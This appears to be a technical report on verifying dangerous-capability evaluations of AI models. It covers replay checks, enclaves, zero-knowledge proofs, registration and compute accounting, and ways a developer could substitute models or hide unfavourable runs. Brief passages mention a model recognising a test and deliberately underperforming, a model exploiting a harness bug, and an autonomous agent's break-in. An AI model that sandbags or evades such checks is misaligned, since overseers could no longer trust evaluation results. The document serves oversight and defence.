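In practice, running the same model on the same prompt often produces different outputs. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

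The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it at that moment, and the batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and the outputs diverge from there.

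Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations responsible so that each adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 1.6 times as long as the ordinary software. The lab had done little to optimise the code, so the slowdown could shrink.

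With batch-invariant code, an auditor can compare hashes of the logged and rerun outputs. But the output may still change with a different type of GPU or a new software version. The manifest therefore has to record both, and an auditor who wants to repeat a 2026 run exactly in 2031 will need a working GPU of the same type.

### Comparing tokens within a tolerance

An auditor without matching hardware and batch-invariant software needs a check that tolerates rounding differences but still detects when a different model produced the outputs. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses the random seed from the original run.

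A language model gives every possible next token a score. At temperatures above zero, common sampling software adds random noise to each score, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same noise. The auditor feeds the logged text through the committed model, adds the noise and finds the token that the model should have picked at each position. When the logged token is a different one, the auditor calculates

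gap = (score + T × noise) for the expected token − (score + T × noise) for the logged token

where T is the temperature. If the totals are 14.2 and 14.1, rounding could easily have reversed the order. If they are 14.2 and 9.0, rounding is an unlikely explanation. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for runs known to be honest. Since the auditor tests each token against the logged text before it, one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

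In experiments with three models of up to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. That is a small amount of text for an agent, since the example campaign uses 24 billion tokens if each run uses two million.

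The check is weaker when hardware varies. When the honest runs used to set the tolerance came from several kinds of GPU setup, the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0 in the largest model. With hardware and software that matched the auditor's, it could distinguish them within a few thousand tokens.

A developer could also alter a few decisive words in a long transcript, which would barely change an average over two million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe other methods of combining the gaps, which give more weight to rare large ones, and an auditor should use one of these methods as well as the average.

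A developer that can choose the seed could try hundreds and log only a run in which the model happened to fail. That transcript would pass the check because the committed model wrote it. The signed plan should therefore also fix how the harness derives each seed, for example by hashing the run number together with a public beacon number.

### Why internal fingerprints are not enough

Another approach is to record some of the model's internal values as it generates text. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compressed record of some of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 194 GB for 24 billion tokens. The auditor runs the text through the model and checks that the new values are close to the recorded ones.

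*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this method while training a model on computers with untrusted owners. Validators could check answers up to 100 times faster than those computers produced them. They could save more time by checking only a random sample, because the owners did not know which answers the validators would check and lost money for invalid ones.

*TOPLOC* reports that its method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the claim about precision, arguing that the method misses small changes because it applies one threshold to every model. When they fitted a threshold to each model in their own tests, TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights after relatively few tokens. The problem therefore seems to be the single threshold, which an auditor can replace with one for each model.

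The bigger problem for an evaluation is that these fingerprints show only that the committed model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A developer could write a failing transcript by hand, run it through model A, and log valid fingerprints. The token check with a fixed seed would expose this, because model A would have generated different text.

### How many runs to check

The auditor doesn't have to replay the whole campaign. Suppose the signed plan sets a threshold of 5 percent for a dangerous ability and the committed model would succeed in 812 of the 12,000 runs. To report fewer than 600 successes, the developer must replace at least 213 of the successful runs with failures. If the auditor picks 300 runs at random, the chance that at least one of them is a replacement is

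1 − (1 − 213/12,000)^300 ≈ 99.5 percent

With 120 runs, it falls to about 88 percent. The auditor should draw the runs with a beacon number published after witnesses have signed the final log head. If the developer knew the selection earlier, it could run those tasks honestly and cheat on the rest.

The auditor also needs the weights, which a frontier developer is unlikely to hand over, so the replay will probably take place on the developer's premises. The auditor must be able to confirm that the weights loaded on the machine match the committed hash, or the developer could substitute model B again.

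### Replaying an agent run

An agent's later messages depend on what its tools returned. A web page may have changed since the test, a search engine may rank its results differently, and a program may print the current time. If the auditor reruns the agent from the first prompt, the agent may soon face a different task.

The token check avoids this difficulty because the auditor feeds in the logged tool results instead of running the tools again, and checks only the words that the model wrote in response. But this doesn't show whether the tool results were genuine. A developer could really run model A but feed it a false "file not found" message whenever it came close to success.

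For tools that run inside the saved container, the auditor can repeat the logged commands and compare the results, allowing for dates and other harmless differences. This won't work for websites and other companies' services. For those, logs kept outside the harness and a copy of each network response with the time it arrived are better evidence.

### How a secure enclave signs a test

A secure enclave is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The chip can sign a statement about the code it loaded, a process called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks for recipients of such a statement. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the hash of the loaded code must match that of an approved version, and the statement must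 contain a fresh random number from the recipient, like the nonce in a timestamp request.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to model evaluations where the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its questions.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates a new encryption key and signs a statement containing the public half of the key and the hash of the image.
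3. The developer checks the statement and sends its model, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, so that harmful code in either cannot change the hashes.
5. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and questions to one overall result, and publishes it in a public log.

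Users can later send prompts to another enclave, which starts only if the developer loads a model whose hash matches the one from the audit. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit result. A developer therefore cannot pass the audit with one model and serve those users a different one.

An evaluation record needs more detail than a single overall result. The logger could also run inside the enclave and add the final log head to the signed statement, which would tie every transcript to the weights. The developer could still test the model on other machines first, and no enclave would record those runs.

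### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights reduced to 4 bits to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
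| Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that ratio matches the ordinary processor's price. The enclave's price was about 48 times the GPU's, and the enclave was 110 times slower. At that speed, one enclave would need more than 400 years to process 24 billion tokens.

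The protocol lets an enclave compress the developer's model and sign a statement linking the two versions, so that a small enclave can test the compressed copy in place of the original. Here the copy's accuracy was 7.5 points lower. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the same 4-bit model scored 48.6 percent on another processor setup. The setups also differed in how much text the model could read at once. Still, a gap that size could put a model with a dangerous ability below the test's threshold, so the enclave should run the model that the developer intends to release.

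### Trusting the chip maker

An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in the company that made the hardware. In the prototype, that company is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. Someone who stole the signing key could attest to tests that never took place. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves through memory faults and traces that a computation leaves outside the protected area.

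Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. This makes it harder to get a false result accepted, but it also puts the weights and questions at greater risk, because a break in any one of the enclaves would expose them.

Even a sound enclave mainly proves what it loaded at launch. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* notes that attestation at launch is now a foundation of the field, while continuous attestation of a running system remains largely undefined. If an attacker, or the model itself, exploited a bug in the harness halfway through a campaign, the launch attestation would not reveal it.

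### GPU enclaves

Some newer GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can work inside an enclave, which removes most of the speed problem. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20 percent on the H100. Schnabl and colleagues more cautiously expected a finished version of their system to take as little as five times as long as normal inference.

Memory is a harder limit for frontier models. A 1 TB checkpoint needs at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Systems built on Google's TPUs or Amazon's own AI chips would need a costly redesign to support GPU enclaves at scale, according to Guo and colleagues.

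Companies have begun to offer the technology to customers. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside an Intel enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it accepts. Anthropic has published a similar design for private inference. Both are meant mainly to protect data, but evaluators could use the same signed statements.

### The TRACE format

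Enclave makers use different formats for their statements, which makes auditing harder. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would host TRACE, a common format that the security company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record combines details of an AI agent's hardware, software, policies and tool use in one signed file.

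The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* has fields for much of what an evaluation manifest needs, including a hash of the weights, a measurement of the enclave's code, a hash of the tool transcript with the number of calls, and a link to a public log. It has no field for the model's answers, the task or the score. An evaluator could put a log head into a custom field or keep it in a separate signed file.

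A weight hash in a TRACE record is strong evidence only if code inside the enclave computed it from the weights in use. The project's reference software runs where an agent calls its tools. If the model runs on another company's servers, that enclave cannot measure the weights, and the hash is only that company's claim about them. An auditor should ask which program computed the hash.

The format already supports Intel and AMD enclaves and the H100, but the June release was a developer preview and the format could still change. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks. Automated build systems can download a package many times a day, so this is a poor measure of how many people use it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive as saying that TRACE can prove what AI agents "actually did". This is an overstatement for actions that happen outside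 the enclave.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that weights with a given hash produced a given answer, without revealing anything else about the weights. Checking the proof would rely on mathematics rather than on trust in the chip maker.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of this kind of proof for whole evaluations. The software turns a model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic steps that a proof can cover. The developer runs the test questions as usual, saves the inputs and outputs, and then generates a proof for each input-output pair that also contains the hash of the weights. Readers check that all the proofs are valid and contain the same hash, then calculate the score from the outputs. A further proof can hide the individual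 outputs and reveal only the score, though the type of model remains visible.

The model can answer at normal speed and the proofs can follow later, an approach that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". They applied it to image classifiers and other small networks, and to a GPT-2-style language model. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, but once the text exists, many computers can generate the proofs in parallel.

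Proving the outputs of larger models still takes a great deal of computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and another system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At 803 seconds per token, proving 24 billion tokens would take one machine about 610,000 years. If one 803-second proof could cover 2,000 tokens of finished text, the total would still be about 305 years. In April 2026, Bicakci judged such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

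According to Guo and colleagues, zkLLM and similar systems use only whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on GPUs. A developer that tested its model with ordinary floating-point arithmetic would have to prove the outputs of a whole-number copy and then show that the copy behaves the same as the original.

### Cheaper proofs that check a sample

Some researchers have given up complete proof in exchange for speed. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the developer commit to every intermediate value in the calculation with a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks a random value in the model's output and checks that

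a_j = φ(sum of w_ij × a_i)

Here a_j is the chosen value, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the committed weights between them, and φ is a fixed function. The auditor then picks one of the a_i at random and checks it the same way, moving back one layer at a time until reaching the input. Checking isolated values at random worked badly in experiments, because two models given the same input often differ noticeably only in the later layers.

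This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check never accepted a model whose behaviour differed greatly from the committed one. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed, but nobody has proved that every forgery will. The theory covers only models that behave very differently from the committed one, so a copy of model A lightly trained to fail certain tasks might go undetected. Each check reveals some of the weights and intermediate values, which the developer of a secret model may refuse to allow.

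Guo and colleagues reduce the computation in another way, by proving only a random selection of answers. In their example, a company cheats on 10 percent of requests, and each check has a 1 percent chance of detecting a false answer. About 3,000 checks then catch the company with 95 percent probability. Their prototype slowed the server by about 1 percent.

This calculation assumes that the company cheats to save money and cannot tell audit requests from ordinary ones. A developer rigging a safety test might be willing to pay for extra computing, and it knows that every request is part of a test. Drawing the sample after the log closes prevents the developer from knowing which requests will be checked, but does not address its willingness to pay. The developer may also need to cheat less often. If 213 of 12,000 runs are false and requests are spread evenly among the runs, the same calculation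 gives about 16,900 checks.

When the developer and an auditor each run the model and get different answers, a judge can settle who is right by checking a single step of the calculation. Anchuri and colleagues describe a search that finds the first step on which the two disagree by repeatedly halving the part of the calculation in dispute. This requires the developer or the auditor to be honest, and both to use arithmetic that gives the same result on both machines.

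### The methods compared

The prices in the table are based on the $0.12 per 100,000 tokens that Schnabl and colleagues paid for GPU inference. At that rate, the campaign's 24 billion tokens come to $28,800. A frontier model would cost far more to run than their 8-billion-parameter model. Replay is cheaper than the original run because, according to Karvonen and colleagues, a GPU often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

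| Method | What it proves | Whom readers trust | Cost for the campaign | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replay | The logged words fit the committed weights and seed, within rounding | The auditor and the machine used for the replay | $6,000 to $10,000 for all runs; under $250 for 300 runs | Weights and transcripts, except from the auditor |
| Processor enclave | Approved code ran the committed model on the committed questions | The chip maker | About $1.4 million | Weights and questions, even from the other party |
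| GPU enclave | The same | The makers of the processor and the GPU | $35,000 at 20 percent overhead; $144,000 at five times the normal cost | The same |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | A whole-number version of the committed model gave these outputs | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | 305 to 610,000 machine-years at the speed of zkLLM | Weights, and individual answers if needed, but not the type of model |
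| Sampled path check | A very different model probably did not produce the outputs | Nobody, but the security is partly conjecture | Seconds to minutes for one token from each run, plus recording the intermediate values | Only the weights and values that the auditor does not sample |

The developer and auditor could also combine the first and third methods by running the auditor's replay program in a GPU enclave. The program could then check 300 randomly chosen runs without anyone outside seeing the weights. At these prices the check would cost at most about $1,200, but a frontier model requires an enclave that spans all the GPUs holding its weights.

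## Runs that were never recorded, and other things the proofs cannot show

A developer can run the same campaign five times and keep a log of only one. That log will pass every check, because hashes, inclusion proofs and timestamps apply only to existing records and cannot rule out other runs.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for AI agents, gives the example of an operator that deletes the records of an embarrassing Tuesday from its log. A witness that stored Tuesday's log head would expose the deletion, but would have nothing to compare if the operator had never logged Tuesday's runs.

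Records can also go missing without any dishonesty. The package's creator, Brian Kuan, told the outlet that the autonomous agent behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took about 17,600 actions over five days. He said that, according to Hugging Face's account, only some of the agent's logs could be recovered.

### The lowest of five campaigns

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 50 percent of runs, and the results of repeated campaigns vary around that rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the variation follows the usual bell curve, the lowest of five results will on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the true rate:

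50 − 1.16 × 2 ≈ 47.7 percent

The table shows how the developer's chances improve with more campaigns if the plan sets a threshold of 48 percent.

| Campaigns | Expected lowest result | Chance that at least one falls below 48 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 16% |
| 5 | 47.7% | 58% |
| 10 | 46.9% | 82% |
| 20 | 46.3% | 97% |

The record of the campaign with the lowest result is genuine, and all its proofs verify. It misleads readers only because they think no other campaigns were run.

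The 2-point figure is an assumption. Chance alone produces that much variation when each campaign has 625 independent runs, and larger campaigns vary less. With 12,000 runs and a true success rate of 6.8 percent, the standard deviation from chance is at most 0.23 points, so the lowest of five results would still be about 6.5 percent.

In a large campaign, a developer can gain more by changing the settings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to pull an estimate towards a number seen earlier. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect. A researcher could even pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present their agreement as evidence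 that the result is robust. Each extra trial takes seconds and costs pennies, and readers of the final paper would not see the other trials.

### Several commitments and one opening

A developer can also commit to every result and still mislead readers. For example, it could complete five campaigns, publish a salted commitment to each result, and later open only the lowest. That opening would be valid, and the other four commitments would look like random numbers. A developer could fake a prediction the same way, by committing separately to "the model will pass" and "the model will fail" before a test, then opening whichever turned out to be right.

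Psychologists face the same problem when they register their experiments in advance. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes "overissuing", in which a researcher registers many nearly identical experiments and reports only the successful ones. Reviewers can't easily spot this because they don't know what else the researcher registered. Hidden commitments are even harder to count, since a timestamp token doesn't name the person who requested it.

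Readers can protect themselves by accepting commitments from only one log, named in the signed plan before the campaign. The log numbers every commitment, and the developer has to open each one or explain why it can't. As with lost salts, readers should assume the worst about an unopened result. However, a developer that tests its own model could sign five plans, each naming a different log. An outside evaluator that has to sign every plan would notice a second plan.

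### False entries and weak tests

A log also preserves false entries, such as "fail" for a run that succeeded. If the developer has committed to the transcripts, an auditor can regrade a random sample and compare the scores. Regrading won't help if somebody changed a transcript before the logger hashed it. Replaying the model on the recorded inputs can expose words falsely attributed to the model, but not a fabricated web page among those inputs.

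A truthful record can also understate what a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, illustrates good reporting with a sample passage about a model that averages 47.3 percent but reaches 68.8 percent in its best run, when the prompt has a more academic framing. A developer that never tried the academic framing would have an accurate record of the lower score. Token budgets matter too. Vaccaro notes that a larger budget can change an agent's strategies as well as its average score.

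The model may recognise that it is being tested and perform badly on purpose. The transcripts would be genuine, and the committed weights would have produced them. Replaying the runs would give the same poor answers and so support the low score.

The manifest is still useful in these cases because it records the prompt, tools and budget. An outside team with access to the same weights can try a better prompt or a larger budget, and any improvement will show how much the first test missed. A second low score is weaker evidence, since the outside team may also have failed to bring out the ability.

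### Evidence that developers select results

In its February 2026 account of the First Proof mathematics challenge, OpenAI wrote that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, as judged by people. It had also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented. OpenAI acknowledged that this process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers can discount the result, but they can't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts at each problem.

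OpenAI later used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten mathematical problems that had gone at least a decade without progress, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out on 1 August that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

The model's ability is hard to judge without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried. If it tried only these ten, the success rate was 100 percent. If it tried 200, the rate was 5 percent, and the 190 failures would have cost at most $380,000 at the same price per problem. OpenAI published versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and failed attempts at other problems don't affect whether those proofs are correct.

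The most detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 variants on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

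To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They disclose in the paper that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than statistical noise, since each had a margin of about 20 points. This is correct, but a developer that can choose between noisy scores can keep the one that is higher by chance.

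LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. The researchers chose how much the simulated scores varied, and this largely determined the size of the advantage. The paper also inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It says the gain disappears as users cast new votes, because the earlier selection doesn't affect them. A finished evaluation campaign isn't corrected this way unless somebody reruns it.

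In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Willison called this disappointing. The rule doesn't stop a developer from testing 27 variants and releasing the highest scorer. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the developer. It now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

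Outside results that might expose selection are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in public records and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of them. Reporting standards can also leave selection hidden. To get full credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer must state how many runs the reported statistics include, but it could do so without mentioning the runs it left out.

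### Registering each campaign in advance

An outside registry could give every campaign a number before its first run, much as the logger writes a start entry for each run. Readers would ignore campaigns without a number, and the developer would have to explain any number without a result. If the registry also published how many campaigns each developer had registered, readers could easily spot a developer that registered too many.

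A developer could still test in secret first and register afterwards, which Yamada calls PARKing (pre-registering after the results are known). Suppose it runs five campaigns, picks the one that scored 47.7 percent, and registers a plan with the same settings. If the harness has to derive its random seeds from a beacon number published after registration, the developer can't reuse the lucky transcripts. It has to run the campaign again, and the expected result is again 50 percent.

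Fresh seeds don't help if the secret campaigns led the developer to a prompt that really lowers the success rate to 45 percent, because the registered campaign will probably score about 45 percent too. Vaccaro therefore proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. The registry couldn't check that the disclosure was complete. Yamada concludes that such tricks can't be fully prevented unless outsiders manage all the data, and recommends that independent laboratories repeat the experiments.

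### What registration did for clinical trials

Medical researchers have much longer experience with registration. Leading medical journals require trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 to be registered before the first patient joins. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them showed a benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered in advance, and only two of them showed a benefit.

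Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half the trials could have claimed success. This suggests that registration makes it harder to select results within a study, although comparing two periods can't prove that registration caused the change. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments as an explanation, because about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods. They also mention the argument that fewer effective drugs were in development.

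Registration has been less successful at getting results published. In March 2026, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to post missing results (FDA, 2026). By its own analysis, 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results in the public register. The agency's head accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) blame most of the gaps on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. They also count only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The register makes it possible to count missing results, but drug developers face little pressure to supply them.

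Researchers also depart from their registered plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined data on 6,314 studies and estimated that 29 to 37 percent had a discrepancy in at least one main outcome. Some of these researchers may have disclosed the change. The review cites a trial in which journals sent peer reviewers information about the registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Publishing an evaluation plan may therefore achieve little unless someone is assigned to compare it with the final report.

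A register that keeps old versions of its entries can reveal false dates. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, searched the version histories of 11,908 trials. In 235 of them, a change to the start date made a late registration appear to be on time, and 158 of these changes came after the trial had ended. Some of the changes may have been honest corrections. An append-only log with outside witnesses would preserve the same kind of evidence for an evaluation.

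Registration would probably catch fewer hidden campaigns in AI than in medicine. A drug trial involves patients, doctors and an ethics committee, so many people outside the company know about it, but an AI developer can repeat an evaluation overnight on its own machines without any outsider knowing.

### An outside gateway for all traffic

An outside party could try to record everything that leaves the developer's machines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. It works in four steps:

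1. The gateway sends the auditor a hash of each piece of traffic, while the developer keeps the data.
2. The developer monitors the auditor's line through an optical splitter, to check that only correct hashes leave the building.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same data.

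The gateway also rewrites the technical headers of each message and changes its timing, because a developer could hide information in either.

The sampling works as it does for replayed runs. With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96 percent chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1 percent of its records.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a design for a gateway, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design requires physical monitoring of the building so that nobody can add another cable or a transmitter, and it doesn't cover other data centres. The gateway is meant to make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but it doesn't directly prevent the work.

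This protects much better against smuggling out large files than against hiding an evaluation. Someone who wants to pick the lowest result from five campaigns needs only five short numbers, which an employee can read from a screen and remember. If the harness and the model run in the same building, the messages between them never reach the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the internal network, which could capture the computation itself. They are preparing a separate paper on these taps.

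### A random sample of outside records

An outside party doesn't need to keep a record of every run to catch a large hidden campaign. Suppose a cloud provider saves a random 5 percent of the runs on its servers and doesn't tell the developer which ones. After the campaign, an auditor checks that every saved run appears in the log. If h runs are missing from the log, the chance that the provider saved at least one of them is

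1 − 0.95^h

The chance of detecting hidden runs is about 95 percent if there are 60 of them and 40 percent if there are ten. A secret repeat of the whole 12,000-run campaign would almost certainly be caught. Sampling individual calls to the model is more effective than sampling whole runs, because a single hidden run with 60 calls then has the same 95 percent chance of being caught.

This only works for machines the provider can observe. If the developer moves the hidden runs to its own cluster, the chance of detecting them is zero, however many there are. The auditor also needs a way to recognise an evaluation run, because engineers use a model for other purposes too and the developer could describe a saved run as debugging. Searching the saved records for the committed task texts would help, although the developer could reword the tasks to avoid a match.

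### Comparing computing use with the log

Hidden runs use computing power, so an auditor can compare the total used with the amount logged. Researchers who study international AI agreements call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding up signed receipts for all the work and idle time in a data centre until they account for its full capacity. An operator could then show that it had no capacity left for a forbidden training run.

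For an evaluation, the auditor can use tokens. If the servers processed 30 billion tokens during the campaign and the log accounts for 24 billion, the difference is enough for

6 billion ÷ 2 million tokens per run = 3,000 runs

The difference doesn't prove there were hidden runs. A grading model, crashed runs and harness tests also use tokens. If the developer's records cover these, the auditor can subtract those tokens and ask about the remainder.

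If there is no reliable token count, the auditor has to estimate use from the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with cloud customers, takes the data from allocation logs, bills and usage records and gives the formula

computing used = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that the work used, is the hardest part to measure. If the auditor assumes 40 percent and the true figure was 32 percent, an honest developer's campaign of 24 billion tokens will look like one of 30 billion. A developer with 3,000 hidden runs could explain a similar gap by claiming that its chips had worked less efficiently than the auditor assumed.

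*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), accounting for most of a cluster's computing use rules out large undeclared work on that cluster. An evaluation campaign may be too small to detect this way. If a developer's servers process 10 trillion tokens in the same three weeks, the missing 6 billion are 0.06 percent of the total. The comparison is more useful when the developer rents a separate cluster for the campaign and the auditor gets the bill directly from the cloud provider. Even then, the developer could run the hidden campaign elsewhere.

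### Sworn statements and whistleblowers

Readers have to rely on people's word about runs on machines that no outsider can see. A senior manager can sign a sworn statement that lists every campaign on the committed model and its close variants between two dates, including pilots and abandoned attempts. The statement should name the tasks and the machines, because a general promise to have disclosed all relevant results leaves too much room for interpretation. It gives regulators a specific claim that they can punish if it is false, though it doesn't detect hidden runs.

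Clinical trials show how unreliable declarations can be when a false one has few consequences. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined what authors told the journal when it asked whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. The figure covers only authors who registered late, so it doesn't show how often authors in general give false answers.

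Blanco and colleagues also followed 176 trials without proper advance registration. Of these, 155 were eventually published, most of them in other journals, and 96 of the 155 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the registration rule. Only about one in six published papers explicitly disclosed the problem. A sworn statement from an AI developer would need stronger penalties and someone with the power to investigate it.

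Whistleblowers can supply the missing evidence, and the commitments make their claims easier to test. Suppose an employee gives a regulator a transcript of a successful run that the developer left out. The regulator can ask the developer for an inclusion proof. If the developer can't produce one, an auditor can check whether the committed weights would generate the same text with the recorded seed. A match would show that the transcript fits the model but not when the run took place, since an employee with access to the weights could have generated the transcript later. Billing records or server logs from the alleged date could help establish when the run happened.

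A whistleblower has to know about the hidden campaign to report it. The more of the work a developer automates, the fewer employees will know, and one engineer may be enough to run an entire campaign.

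## How much of this to require

An auditor, a regulator or a company buying an AI system rarely needs every safeguard. Each one takes staff time, and some do not yet work on frontier models. Which safeguards to require depends on which doubt about the test result would change their decision.

### Three packages for one campaign

For the September campaign of 12,000 runs and 24 billion tokens, the safeguards fall into three packages. The basic package fixes the manifest and the final report with outside timestamps. The log package adds a witnessed log of every run and keeps all transcripts. The enclave package also runs the campaign inside GPU enclaves and has an outside party compare the computing used with the log.

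| | Basic package | Log package | Enclave package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff days to set up | 5 | 40 | 200 or more |
| Staff days per campaign | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Other costs | Almost none | A few hundred dollars for storage | $6,000 to $115,000 in extra computing |
| What outsiders learn | That the developer stamped something, and when | The schedule and rough size of the campaign | Also the total computing used |
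| Doubts removed | The developer changed the manifest or report later | The developer changed or dropped a logged run later | Another model wrote the answers, or the observed machines did hidden runs |
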